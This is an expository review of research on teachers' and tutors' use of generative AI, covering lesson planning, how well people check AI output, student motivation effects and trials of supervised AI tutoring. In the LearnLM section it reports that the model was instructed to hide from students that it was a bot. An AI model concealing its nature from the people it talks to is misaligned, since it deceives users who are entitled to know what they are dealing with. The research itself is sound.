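In *Bots and Beginners* (Kessner and Kaka, 2025), ten experienced social studies teacher educators rated lesson plans by generative AI higher than plans by trainee teachers. *Can ChatGPT Make Quality Social Studies Lesson Plans?*, by the same researchers, reports that the raters did not know who had written each plan and consistently favoured the AI plans for their organisation and design. Raters can see whether a plan is well organised without knowing whether it suits a particular class, so the ratings may overstate the chatbot's advantage in a real school.

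### Trainee teachers who prepared with a chatbot

If a chatbot writes better plans than a trainee, the trainee has less reason to practise planning. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education*, studied 53 second-year university students in China who were learning to design chemistry lessons. The two classes had the same instructor, topics and classroom activities for 11 weeks. Before each of nine sessions, one class explored guiding questions with a chatbot, while the other answered the same questions from assigned readings.

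At the end, the students designed lessons, and two trained raters scored them against the criteria of a national teaching competition. Both classes had improved, but the class that used the readings scored significantly higher. The class that used chatbots had a more positive attitude to the course. This resembles the student trials in which people enjoyed working with AI without learning more.

The reported statistics imply a gap of more than one standard deviation, which is hard to attribute to nine rounds of homework. The study was a quasi-experiment with only one class in each condition, so other differences between the classes may explain part of the gap. The readings also included curriculum standards and model lessons, from which students probably learned a lot about what the raters wanted. Giving both classes those documents would have made the test of the chatbot fairer.

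Zhang and colleagues suspect that the chatbots' fluent, complete-looking answers led trainees to settle on a plan too early, though the study did not test this. They recommend requiring trainees to record which curriculum standard or model lesson supports each important decision, so that they can't skip the checking.

### How well reviewers catch errors

Even teachers who know their subject can miss a model's mistakes. The Hechinger Report, covering a conference on educational measurement in April 2026, quotes Victoria Yaneva of the National Board of Medical Examiners as saying there is growing evidence that people are getting worse at checking AI output. She also said AI enthusiasts are more likely than sceptics to miss errors. The article does not name the research behind these remarks.

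*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 people that supports the second remark. Participants reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. Their attitude to AI predicted their performance better than their demographic characteristics did. The sceptics caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, so they were not simply rejecting everything.

The researchers measured these attitudes rather than assigning them, so making a teacher more sceptical might not make them a better checker. The participants were also not teachers reviewing material in their own subject. If the pattern holds in schools, the teachers who use AI most may be worse at checking its output, because they are probably the most enthusiastic about it.

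The same experiment found that requiring participants to correct the errors they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. One likely reason is that accepting a suggestion took less work than rejecting it. A teacher with a faulty worksheet late at night is in a similar position, because fixing it takes longer than printing it as it is. If a school required teachers to write a report on every error, they might report fewer errors even if the number of errors did not fall.

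Checking also finds fewer errors per hour as models improve. Suppose a model makes an error in 2% of quiz questions and a teacher needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking 50 questions takes 25 minutes, about the weekly time saving in the English trial, and finds one error on average. If a better model makes an error in 0.2% of questions, finding one takes more than four hours on average, and few people would keep checking for that long.

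Giving up checking might not do serious harm to accuracy. A teacher who catches 80% of the older model's errors lets through 4 errors in every 1,000 questions, while one who never checks the newer model lets through 2. But the second teacher has stopped working through the questions, and so no longer notices that students are likely to choose block C.

### Faults that careful reading can miss

A worksheet can be factually correct and still not suit the class. Suppose the density quiz asks students to find a volume from a mass and a density. This requires rearranging density = mass ÷ volume, and the class may not learn to rearrange equations until the spring. A teacher who knows the class will notice the problem, but one covering for a colleague may not, and a model that was not given the year's plan will not detect it.

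CSBA's *Research highlights areas of concern with AI teacher assistants* summarises a Common Sense Media report on planning tools made for teachers, including Khanmigo's Teacher Assistant and MagicSchool. According to the report, these tools can produce low-quality, incoherent materials without proper oversight, undermining the curriculum a school has paid for. Each worksheet might look fine on its own, so someone has to read it alongside the lessons before and after.

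Bias in test questions is even harder for one teacher to see. A probability question about a batting order may be easy for students who follow baseball and confusing for those who don't, even if both groups understand probability equally well. Test developers look for this by comparing students from different groups who did equally well on the rest of the test. If 70% of one group answers the question correctly and only 50% of the other does, something besides their understanding of probability is probably affecting the answers. A teacher with 30 students has too few to make that comparison.

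Researchers could make it for them, but they have hardly started. The Hechinger Report describes a review, presented at the same conference, of roughly 250 studies of AI-written test questions and AI scoring. Only one of them examined whether the results were biased against certain students.

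## How students fare when their teachers use a language model

The English trial of ChatGPT for lesson preparation measured teachers' time and the quality of their materials, but not how the lessons affected students. The time saved goes to the teacher, so it may not help students, who receive only the lesson. When a teacher hands out a worksheet without reading it, the students suffer for work that someone else skipped, unlike a student who copies an answer.

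Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*. One person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to do a job, but the agent has somewhat different interests and the principal cannot easily see how well the agent does it. A car owner has this problem with a mechanic. In a school, the teacher is the agent, and the principals are the students, along with the parents and school leaders who act for them.

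Suppose a history teacher spends an hour every Sunday planning a lesson for 28 students, and a language model cuts this to ten minutes. The teacher saves 50 minutes, but if each student pays attention for five fewer minutes, the class loses 140 minutes of attention in total. Even a diligent, caring teacher could make this trade, because the time saved is obvious and nobody records the lost attention.

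### A trial in Turkish private schools

The best evidence on students comes from *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, 2026), a randomised trial in a chain of private middle and high schools in Turkey. Sungu also worked on the earlier Turkish trial in which students practised mathematics with a chatbot. In the new trial, a randomly chosen group of teachers could use an AI teaching assistant for ten weeks in spring 2025, while the rest taught as usual. The analysis covers 193 teachers and 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12 at 14 schools.

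The researchers randomised 85 whole subject departments. *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, a commentary on the study, explains that they did this because colleagues in a department often share materials. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on a database of material from Turkey's national curriculum. It had preset options for jobs such as planning a lesson, writing an exam or correcting a misconception. Teachers got an hour of training, and some also received weekly emails about how much they had used the tool.

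Students whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Together, these ratings measure *intrinsic motivation*, the desire to learn something for its own sake, which fell by 0.11 standard deviations. The drop was larger when the teacher had used AI heavily before the trial.

For one student, 0.11 SD is a small change. A student who would have been at the median for motivation would fall to about the 46th percentile. On a 1-to-5 enjoyment scale with an SD of one point, the average would fall by about this much if three students in a class of 28 each gave a rating one point lower. Few teachers would notice that, but it could add up if it continued for years in most of a student's courses.

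Average exam scores did not change significantly when teachers used a language model. The exams were standardised and came from outside the schools, so this result does not depend on how strictly each teacher marked. But Kirschner reports in *Efficient ≠ Good* that scores fell by 0.129 SD among students of lower-performing teachers, and that these students' confidence in their own ability fell by 0.183 SD. An average student would drop to about the 45th percentile in exam scores and the 43rd in confidence. The exam loss is slightly larger than the gain from a typical education programme. Kirschner adds that students of stronger teachers showed no reliable harm and may have gained a little.

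The split between stronger and weaker teachers may not reflect teaching skill alone. The researchers classed teachers by how their classes had scored before the trial compared with other classes in the same department. A teacher could rank low because of poor teaching or weaker students, so the assistant's materials may simply have suited struggling students less well.

Exam scores were also bunched near the top. Students who get nearly everything right with or without the assistant cannot show much gain or loss, so the exam was better at detecting changes in weaker classes. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that students of stronger teachers lost nothing.

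The researchers did not measure motivation before the trial, so they could not check that the groups were equally motivated at the start. Random assignment makes a large initial gap unlikely, but the difference in motivation was only 0.11 SD and the trial covered only 85 departments, so a small initial gap could explain some of it. Sturgill (2026), in *GenAI Can Make Some Tasks Easier. But At What Cost?*, describes a larger pool of 24 institutions and 4,500 students. If the trial started with that pool, many students are missing from the analysis, which could bias the comparison if more of them dropped out of one group than the other.

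The data include more than 14,000 student-course pairs, or about five courses per student. Some students probably had one teacher with the assistant and another without it. A dull mathematics course taught without the assistant could make a history course taught with it seem more interesting by comparison, which would exaggerate the assistant's effect. It could also put a student off school in general, which would hide some of the effect.

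### What teachers asked the assistant to do

About 66% of teachers' conversations with the assistant were requests for materials such as lecture notes, homework, exams and syllabuses. Only 16% were about feedback, misconceptions or adapting a lesson to students at different levels, even though the tool had presets for all of these.

The median conversation contained two messages from the teacher. For example, a teacher might have asked for a worksheet on photosynthesis and then asked the assistant to shorten it. Sungu and colleagues take this as a sign that teachers mostly accepted the assistant's output with little revision.

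On average, teachers did not change their minds about whether AI helps students learn. But those who had used AI more before the trial became more pessimistic, and those who had used it less became more optimistic. Sungu and colleagues suggest that people are at first awed by a tool that can respond instantly to any request, and only later notice its drawbacks. This is plausible, but the trial compared different teachers over one term and did not follow any teacher through both stages.

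The heavy users may also have been right about their own classes, since their students' motivation fell the most. The light users' growing optimism is more worrying, because average exam scores did not support it. Teachers presumably judge the assistant partly by how good its worksheets look and how much time it saves, and a new user sees both straight away.

This complicates the principal-agent explanation. If teachers knew their lessons were getting worse and accepted this to save time, schools would need to check their work or reward better teaching. If they thought the lessons were just as good, showing them the results might be enough. The changes in belief suggest that at least some teachers misjudged the effect, though they do not rule out the first possibility.

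### Whether teachers used the assistant as a crutch

Sungu told the reporter Jill Barshay in FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* that "teachers, just like students or coders, might be using AI as a crutch." If so, teachers handed over work they should have done themselves, as students did with the plain chatbot in the earlier trial. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treated the output as a first draft and adapted it, while weaker ones were more likely to use it unchanged.

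The short conversations and the losses among students of lower-performing teachers both fit this account. But these logs, like the SchoolAI records, leave out any revising that teachers did elsewhere. The researchers also did not observe lessons or analyse the materials, so they could not tell whether lower-performing teachers revised less.

Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial compares access to this assistant with whatever teachers would otherwise have done, including asking ChatGPT. Sungu thinks the results may, if anything, understate the risk of relying heavily on AI. That would be true if the comparison teachers' use of AI was also harming their students.

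But the larger drop among heavy users is odd if AI itself is the problem. Giving an assistant to someone who already uses ChatGPT every day should change less than giving one to someone who never does. Perhaps the assistant made it easier for heavy users to delegate even more. Or perhaps it wrote duller materials than the tools they had chosen, in which case the result reflects this assistant more than AI in general. The weekly emails may also have encouraged some teachers to use the assistant when they would have been better off without it.

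The trial is good evidence that giving teachers this assistant lowered motivation, but weaker evidence about why. Walker and colleagues caution that it did not establish that the way teachers used the tool caused the effects. A trial could test the crutch explanation by randomly requiring some teachers to revise each draft before using it, letting the others print it unchanged, and comparing the two groups' students.

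The weaker teachers' results are also the opposite of those for live suggestions to tutors, which most helped less experienced and lower-rated tutors. Planning tools seem to save less experienced teachers the most time. In *Does using Aila … reduce the time teachers spend planning lessons?*, the Education Endowment Foundation, an English research charity, reports that the lesson-planning tool Aila saved about 49 minutes a week and most benefited teachers who were new or less confident in their knowledge. If these teachers overlap with the lower-performing ones in Turkey, the teachers most tempted to delegate may be those whose students could be harmed most. The English trial did not report pupil results, so it cannot confirm this.

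### Losing a teacher's own voice

Another explanation is that the lessons became more generic. Sungu told Barshay that teachers who use AI-generated material lose their personal voice, and that uniform material is more boring even if it is technically good enough.

A physics teacher explaining acceleration might use the school bus that struggles up the hill outside, which half the class rode that morning. A language model without information about the school is more likely to suggest a car that goes from 0 to 20 metres per second in five seconds. The car example is correct and uses the same calculation, but students have less reason to care about it. They may also hear similar examples in several courses if many of their teachers use the same tool.

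De Bruyckere (2026), in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?*, discusses the researchers' second proposed explanation, that teachers think less about their lessons. Ordering a lesson, choosing examples and predicting where students will go wrong is also how teachers get better at teaching, so a teacher who skips this work may improve more slowly over a career.

These explanations predict somewhat different results. If lessons lose the teacher's voice, they would become less interesting, but exam scores would not necessarily fall, which is what happened on average. If teachers think less about their lessons, students should also learn less, especially when the teacher knows less to begin with, which fits the results for lower-performing teachers. Both explanations could be true. The loss of voice should be easier to prevent, for example by having teachers supply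 the examples and the model supply the practice questions.

Sungu, who uses AI to create games and polls for university teaching, said the output seemed impressive at first, but the examples and numbers made no sense. Fixing them took as much time as the tool had saved. The English trials did find that teachers saved time, but Sungu's experience suggests that some of that saving comes from leaving errors uncorrected.

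### Students in Bogotá and the United States

Sungu argues that teachers need training, guardrails and better interfaces, and does not rule out AI in teaching. Kirschner objects that advocates of classroom technology often blame bad results on how schools used it. The objection is fair, but researchers can test whether better training and design help.

*Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) reports early results from an ongoing trial in low-income public schools in Bogotá, Colombia, where mathematics teachers in grades 6 to 9 got an AI lesson-planning platform called ShaIA. Before the platform writes anything, teachers describe their class, choose the 10 to 15 factors that matter most for their students from a list of 35, and select strategies to address them. They also got an in-person course, workshops, school visits and webinars. The program cost $1,096 per teacher,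 and about three-quarters of that paid for this support rather than the software.

After about three months, students in schools that had the platform scored roughly 0.2 SD higher in mathematics than students in comparison schools. This estimate is fragile because the researchers had tested students at only 29 of the 158 schools in the trial at that point, and had not chosen them at random. When they used only schools from groups where random assignment had gone to plan, the estimate fell to between 0.06 and 0.13 SD, which could easily be due to chance.

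The teachers who used the platform did so about nine times on average, and teachers attended about half of the training. An effect of 0.2 SD would be surprisingly large for so little use. If it holds up in the final results, the training may explain much of it, but the trial can't test this because no group got the training without the platform.

Evidence from the United States is weaker still. *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (2026) reports slightly higher reading scores among students whose teachers used a platform called Colleague AI more. The difference was about 0.025 SD at the average level of use, three hours over four months. Teachers chose whether to use the platform, and those who did may have been more energetic in other ways too.

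*The Impacts of AI Tools for Instruction on Learning* (Biehl et al., 2026) describes a plan for a larger trial that would randomly assign mathematics teachers in 400 Dominican public schools to one of three AI platforms, with training and continuing support, and measure students' scores on end-of-year exams.

### When students know that a teacher used AI

Nobody told the Turkish students that their teachers were using AI, so their lower ratings probably came mainly from the lessons themselves, though some students may have guessed. Students who are told may react differently.

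Sturgill cites a 2025 survey by Inside Higher Ed in which about 40% of college students thought it was fine for teachers to use generative AI and about 40% thought it was harmful. Students object more consistently to AI grading. Some find it hypocritical for a teacher to grade with AI when students may not use it for the same assignment. Others find the feedback generic, or think a teacher who uses AI is being lazy, which annoys them more when they pay high fees.

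Sturgill compares teachers' use of language models with the pandemic, when some university teachers assigned videos that other people had made. Some students complained that their teachers had stopped teaching, and a few tried to sue for a refund. They objected to the absence of their own teacher, even though the videos were good. A well-made AI worksheet could cause the same complaint.

Students sometimes respond well to what a model writes, however. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Zhao and colleagues (2026) with 197 American college students, in which feedback from GPT-5 produced the same learning gains as feedback from a human educator. Students rated the AI feedback as clearer, more specific and more motivating. In German secondary schools, students also rated immediate AI feedback on their essays as more useful and motivating, though they did not revise their essays more thoroughly.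 Students liked the feedback but were bored by the worksheets, perhaps because feedback responds to something a student has just written, while a worksheet goes to the whole class.

Morris and Maes (2026), also in Walker's review, tested how labelling feedback as human or AI affects learners. After a coding tutorial, 148 adults received feedback written by a language model but labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. People engaged more with feedback labelled as human, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants who doubted the human label tended to disengage and write simpler code. Doubt may not have caused this, because it was not randomly assigned and people who were already losing interest may have been more suspicious.

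These were paid adults in a single session, not teenagers who see the same teacher all year. A teenager who finds out that a teacher secretly used AI may also lose some trust in the teacher. But an educator writing for Edutopia notes that many students remain sceptical even when teachers explain how and why they use AI.

Telling students that their teacher used AI would at least reduce the principal-agent problem, because students and parents could then ask how much of a lesson the teacher had written or checked. But it might lower students' motivation in classes where the teacher had carefully revised the materials. None of these studies measured how students respond over a whole course when their teacher is open about using AI.

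## Tools that keep a teacher or tutor between the model and the student

Some tools put a teacher or tutor between the model and the student, so that someone who knows the subject can stop a bad answer. How well this protects the student depends on how much of the model's output the teacher or tutor reads, and how carefully.

Suppose a 10-year-old adds 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the tops and the bottoms, and gets 2/5. A human tutor chatting with the child could press a button to see a model's suggested replies, such as "Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2?", and send one or write something else. Or the model could draft every reply, and a tutor would approve, change or replace each draft before the child sees it. If the child has handed in the work, the model could draft feedback for a marker to edit. The child could also question a chatbot directly, in a lesson where the teacher sets the goal and leads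 a discussion afterwards.

| Arrangement | What the model receives | What the person decides | What the student sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live suggestions | Part of a tutoring chat | Whether to ask for suggestions, and which to use | The tutor's message |
| Approval before sending | The question, the student's mistake and the chat | Whether to approve, edit or replace each draft | The message the tutor approved |
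| Drafted feedback | The student's work and the marking criteria | Which comments to insert, edit or ignore | The comments the marker chose |
| Teacher-led classroom use | The teacher's opening prompt and the students' messages | The topic, the prompt and the discussion | The model's replies, then the discussion |

In the first three arrangements, a tutor or marker could stop the message if the model wrongly praised the answer 2/5. In the classroom, the child would read it first, and the teacher might hear about it later or not at all.

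### Suggestions during a live session

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested live suggestions for tutors in a chat-based mathematics programme for struggling students in grades 3 to 6. FEV Tutor, a company that employs full-time online tutors, ran the sessions for a large school district in the southern United States and randomly assigned some tutors to get the tool. Students usually changed tutors between sessions, so many had sessions both with and without the tool. The analysis covers 783 tutors, 1,013 students and 4,136 sessions over about seven weeks in spring 2024. Some accounts give larger numbers, probably because the company first assigned 900 tutors.

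When a tutor pressed a button, the software removed names from the recent messages, sent them to a language model and showed three possible replies. The tutor could edit one, ask for a new version or choose from a list of other teaching strategies. The researchers developed the method by having experienced teachers think aloud about how to respond to mistakes.

Each lesson had an exit ticket, a short test that students had to pass before moving to the next topic. The pass rate was 62% with tutors who lacked the tool and 66% with tutors who had it. The gain was largest among the lowest-rated third of tutors, whose students' pass rate was 56% without the tool and 65% with it. Among the least experienced third, it was 61% without the tool and 68% with it. With the tool, both groups' students did at least as well as students of the best-rated or most experienced tutors who lacked it.

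Tutors used the tool sparingly, clicking on it a little over 2,000 times in 2,014 sessions. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it in a session raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points. Given the average gain of 4 points, this implies that tutors used it in about 29% of sessions. The 14-point estimate assumes that the tool had no effect in the other sessions, and it would be too high if tutors learned from the suggestions and taught better without them afterwards.

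The researchers also analysed the tutors' messages with software trained to recognise teaching strategies. Tutors with the tool asked students about 10% more often to explain their thinking, and gave generic praise such as "That's a good try!" less often. These differences are a plausible reason for the higher pass rate, though the trial tested the tool as a whole, not each strategy separately.

The trial found no significant gain on end-of-year tests, but it was poorly suited to detecting one because it was short and students alternated between tutors with and without the tool. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that a full year of access might add 0.024 SD, which is very little. The evidence therefore supports better performance on the topic just taught, but it is unclear whether students remember more months later.

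Tutor CoPilot helped weaker tutors most, while the assistant in the Turkish schools lowered the scores of weaker teachers' students. Walker and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to what the tools produce and the expertise needed to judge and adapt it. A tutor can probably judge one suggested question about fractions more easily than a teacher can judge a whole worksheet, and the student's next message shows whether the question worked.

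Tutors who ask for help may be the least able to evaluate it. This is less of a risk in primary-school mathematics, because an adult tutor usually knows the answer and needs help explaining it. In interviews, tutors mostly complained that the suggested wording was "too smart" for the children, so they had to simplify it.

### Approving each reply before sending it

In Tutor CoPilot, the model contributes only when the tutor asks, whereas in the British trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the model drafted every reply and a tutor had to review each one. Google ran the trial of its LearnLM model in May and June 2025 with Eedi, an online mathematics platform. The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools and 17 tutors, all qualified teachers.

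When students got the first question on a topic wrong, Eedi gave some a prewritten hint and offered others a chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly decided whether the tutor would write the messages or supervise LearnLM. The model received the question, the student's wrong answer and Eedi's explanation of the misconception behind it, so it did not have to diagnose the mistake on its own. Tutors supervising LearnLM were told to revise each of its drafts until they would be happy to send it themselves.

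Students' screens looked the same in both kinds of chat, and the model had a hidden instruction not to reveal that it was a bot. The students had learned during the consent process that tutors might use AI.

| Help after a mistake | Corrected the mistake on a second try | Got the first question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
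| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Performance on the next topic is the more useful measure, because students answered that question without fresh help. Students who had chatted with LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those who had chatted with a tutor alone. The plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so the result is encouraging but could be due to chance. The researchers counted only students who went on to the next topic the same day, so they did not test longer-term learning.

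The measured gap between tutoring and hints may be slightly too large. The researchers counted students who cancelled a chat before it began as having received a hint. If less motivated students cancelled more often, this would have lowered the hint group's results.

The trial also had no group in which LearnLM replied without supervision. The model and a teacher together did at least as well as a teacher alone, but the trial cannot show how much the teacher's checking contributed.

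### Whether approving nearly everything counts as checking

Tutors sent 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts, or 74.4%, without changing a character. The approval rate alone does not show whether the drafts were good or the tutors had stopped reading them properly.

The tutors' changes to the other 926 drafts suggest that they were reading messages before approving them. The most common reason for a change, in 44.3% of cases, was the pace of the conversation. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had the answer and wanted to move on. Another 33.6% of changes made a message clearer or more accurate in context, and 19.5% adjusted its tone, often by deleting an emoji.

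The review found five factual errors, all small. In one, the model gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2. The tutor changed the digit, but a tutor skimming for tone could easily have missed the error. In another, the model told a student who had apparently chosen "Impossible" that they had chosen "Certain". A third draft contained a stray Chinese word for "triangle".

The researchers report these five errors as 0.1% of all drafts, but they looked for errors only among drafts that the tutors had changed. Any wrong message that a tutor approved unchanged would be among the 2,691 drafts they didn't search, so the model may have made more errors than the five that tutors caught. The published figures are consistent with 7 errors, of which tutors caught most, or with 36 (1% of drafts), of which they caught about one in seven.

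Time pressure may keep tutors from checking drafts carefully. After the trial, six of the tutors supervised LearnLM while six others played students, with a new student arriving every minute. The supervising tutors handled an estimated 41 sessions an hour each. A typical session in the trial had about eight turns, so if each turn needed one draft, a tutor would have about 11 seconds per draft, including the time to read the student's message. That is probably enough to check a one-line question about fractions but too little for a long explanation.

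Eedi could directly measure how well tutors check drafts by occasionally giving them one with a planted error and recording the share they catch. If a tutor approved such a draft, Eedi would hold it back from the student. The exercise might also keep tutors alert, but it would add work, and they might resent it.

Tutors in the trial found one error per 723 drafts. At 11 seconds per draft, finding each error took about 2.2 hours of reading, or roughly £78 at the hourly rate the researchers assume for an online tutor. But the tutors changed about one draft in four, mostly to avoid frustrating students or to make a message clearer. On this evidence, the supervising tutors were more useful for judging what students needed than for catching errors, at least in a subject where the platform supplies a verified answer to every question.

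### Feedback drafted for a marker

A model can go wrong in more ways on an essay, but a marker has more time than a live tutor to check its suggestions. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-drafted feedback in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan, with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For each of two essays, students submitted a draft, got feedback and then submitted a final version. The researchers randomly chose which teaching assistants would have AI suggestions for the first essay, then swapped the groups for the second.

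For each marking criterion, such as explaining that buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the student had met the criterion and drafted a comment. The comment praised the student or asked a question that hinted at what was missing. Assistants saw the draft beside a standard comment from earlier terms. The box for the final comment started empty, so no comment reached a student unless an assistant entered it.

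Assistants with suggestions wrote an average of 10.5 comments per first draft on the first essay and 15.1 on the second, compared with 6.6 and 7.5 for assistants without suggestions. Students whose assistants had suggestions also wrote better final versions, by about 5 percentage points or 0.50 SD after adjustment for the quality of the first draft.

The 5-point gain calls for some caution because Lu and colleagues scored the essays with the same model and method that drafted the comments. Students who received comments based on GPT-4o's reading of the criteria may have revised their essays to suit that reading. An expert who marked 60 of the essays agreed with the model on about 85% of judgements, which is decent, but the disagreements are large relative to a 5-point gain.

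After submitting the final version, students could take a quiz on the same economics for extra credit. Those who had received AI-supported feedback averaged 59% and the others 56%, which was not a significant difference. Lu and colleagues suggest that revising one essay gives students too little practice on each idea. Students also had the comments to help them while they revised, so a better revision without a better quiz score resembles the results of several student-facing trials.

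The assistants also spent about as long on each essay with the suggestions as without them, although some felt that they were working faster. In interviews, several said that they judged a criterion themselves before looking at the model's suggestion, and that working out why the two differed took extra time.

The records show how people check the model's work more clearly than the Eedi trial does. Assistants overturned 11.3% of the model's judgements about whether a student had met a criterion, but corrected the highlighted sentences only 11 times in 703 essays, because the judgements determined the scores and the highlights never reached the final feedback. People seem to check more carefully when the result carries their name or affects someone's grade.

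The assistants overturned nearly five of the model's judgements per first draft on the first essay, but fewer than one on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the fall to clearer criteria, which they had refined with the instructors. The assistants may also have come to trust the model and looked less closely. The expert's marking can't show whether they did, because the researchers pooled the results for the two essays. But the expert disagreed with the model somewhat more often than the assistants did, so the assistants may have missed some of its mistakes.

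*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a term-long trial in which teaching assistants graded an assignment before those in the AI group saw a draft of written feedback, which they could send, change or ignore. Giving feedback was optional for everyone and is often skipped, so the trial tested whether a draft makes teaching assistants more willing to give it. Because the draft appeared after grading, it could not influence that grade.

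Walker and colleagues conclude from trials that educators who received drafts or suggestions gave more feedback, of higher quality, without spending more time. More feedback could matter a lot in a large course where many students get none. But the Michigan quiz is a reminder that students may improve one piece of work without learning much they can use on the next.

### Lessons built around a chatbot

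The fourth arrangement lets students talk to the model directly while the teacher organises the lesson. The largest test of this approach in schools is the trial of Gemini's Guided Learning mode in Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that the trial covered 48 mathematics classes in grades 7 and 8 at 12 government-supported schools between October and December 2025. The researchers randomly assigned half of the classes in each school and grade to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons.

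Before each of these lessons, the teacher set learning objectives and wrote the first prompt for students to type. In the lesson, the teacher introduced the topic and students worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer. The class then discussed what they had learned, and the teacher summarised the main points. One student in each pair typed while the other took notes and helped think, and they swapped roles in the next lesson. Students could not switch to ordinary Gemini because the researchers had locked their accounts to Guided Learning.

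Of the 1,763 students who took part, 1,423 took the mathematics tests both before and after. Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher on the final test than students in the other classes, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. This estimate adjusts for earlier scores, which matters because the Gemini classes started slightly behind. Without the adjustment, the difference is 0.216 SD and could be due to chance.

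The gains varied widely by students' starting level and grade. Students who began one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 SD, while those who began one below gained about 0.06. In grade 8 the gain was about 0.35 SD, but in grade 7 the Gemini classes did 0.08 SD worse than the others. There were only 16 grade 7 classes, so that result may not hold elsewhere. Still, many of the students struggled to read the long English replies, and the youngest and weakest may have gotten the least from them.

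The chat records from Sierra Leone look very different from those of the plain chatbot in Turkey, where students asked for answers more often as the weeks went by. Conversations aimed at getting a solution made up 25% of messages in the first week and 5% over the whole trial, and Gemini gave a direct solution in about 2% of its messages. A Gemini model classified the messages, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the trend is clear enough. Guided Learning probably helped, and having a teacher in the room may have helped too.

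Google has an interest in the result. Google DeepMind led the research, and Google.org, the company's charitable arm, supported it alongside the Gates Foundation. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) also lists Sierra Leone's education ministry as a supporter. Fab AI, an organisation that promotes AI for education in poorer countries, led the evaluation. Oxford MeasurEd, a research consultancy, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. The researchers also registered their analysis plan in advance. These are serious safeguards, but a replication by people with no stake in Gemini would still be useful.

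It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the chatbot, because the Gemini classes also got tablets, pair work and a new lesson structure, while the comparison classes continued with ordinary lessons. Teachers in both groups had attended the same day of training, so extra training doesn't explain the gain. But 13 teachers in the focus groups described using Gemini to prepare lessons, although they had been told to use it only in class. If this improved their teaching, it would have helped students in the Gemini classes and in some of the comparison classes, since many teachers taught both.

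*LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated analysis that pools studies of AI in mathematics teaching, similarly concludes that generative AI may help most when it is part of regular teaching, group work or sessions led by a teacher or tutor. However, it also calls for more rigorous research.

Teachers did not strictly check the model's replies in these lessons. The Gemini classes exchanged about 113,000 messages with the chatbot, over about 15 hours of lessons per class. That is roughly 118 replies from Gemini per class in a 45-minute lesson, far more than a teacher could read while walking around the room. One teacher described children calling out for help "from all angles". Others found it hard to guide the whole class at once because pairs had different questions on their screens.

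The discussion afterwards protects students here, because a wrong idea may come out in front of someone who can correct it. The partner at the same screen may also notice something odd. Both safeguards are better at catching a misunderstanding that many students share than a single false statement in one pair's chat.

The Colleague AI platform gives teachers a summary of each student's conversation and lists common questions and points of confusion. In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), teachers in a pilot rated more than 140 of these summaries. They found 90% easy to understand, but gave only about two-thirds a clear "yes" for accuracy. A teacher who relies on the summaries depends on a model to report what the student was told, and reads the report after the student has moved on.

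Summaries may be more useful for deciding which students need attention than for catching errors. Walker and colleagues also conclude that AI can help teachers encourage students to complete their assignments, which is worthwhile even if completing them is a weak measure of learning.

### What the human check costs

Live suggestions are the cheapest of these tools to add to existing tutoring. Wang and colleagues put the cost of Tutor CoPilot at about $20 per tutor per year, and cite an estimate of at least $4,800 per teacher for a coaching programme. The district still has to pay for the tutors, so the tool improves human tutoring without making it much cheaper.

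In the Eedi simulation, a supervised session cost about £0.86, 14% less than an ordinary session at about £1.00. Supervised sessions took longer, at 5.1 minutes against 3.9, because tutors handled 3.5 conversations at once instead of 2.3. The model accounted for less than half a penny of the cost and almost all the rest was the tutor's time, so a school that removed the tutor could cut the price of a session by more than 99%.

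The evidence on whether a human tutor is worth the money is mixed. *Research on AI Tutoring* (2026), a brief from the National Student Support Accelerator, a Stanford research centre, concludes that adding a human to an AI tutor helped engagement but not achievement. But Lu and colleagues cite two studies in which middle school students learned more mathematics from AI and human tutoring together than from AI alone. The Stanford brief finds the strongest results so far in tools built for human tutors, which fits the Tutor CoPilot trial.

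Without a human, many students may not use an AI tutor at all. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring* (Langreo, 2026) describes a study in which 40% to 47% of students working independently never used the AI platform. Matthew Kraft, an economist at Brown University, told Langreo that AI cannot ensure high attendance, sustained tutoring or strong relationships. Low use is a better reason to pay a tutor to supervise than the five errors that Eedi's tutors caught, because students who never log in don't benefit from an accurate model.

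The accuracy argument for human review is stronger where the model makes more mistakes. In the economics course, assistants rejected about one in nine of the model's judgements, and students would have received many misleading comments without them. A history or literature teacher has no bank of verified answers to give the model, so errors are probably more common there and harder to catch in 11 seconds. Paying for a careful check makes most sense in those subjects, and it would be reasonable to spend less on checking short mathematics hints that come with a verified solution.

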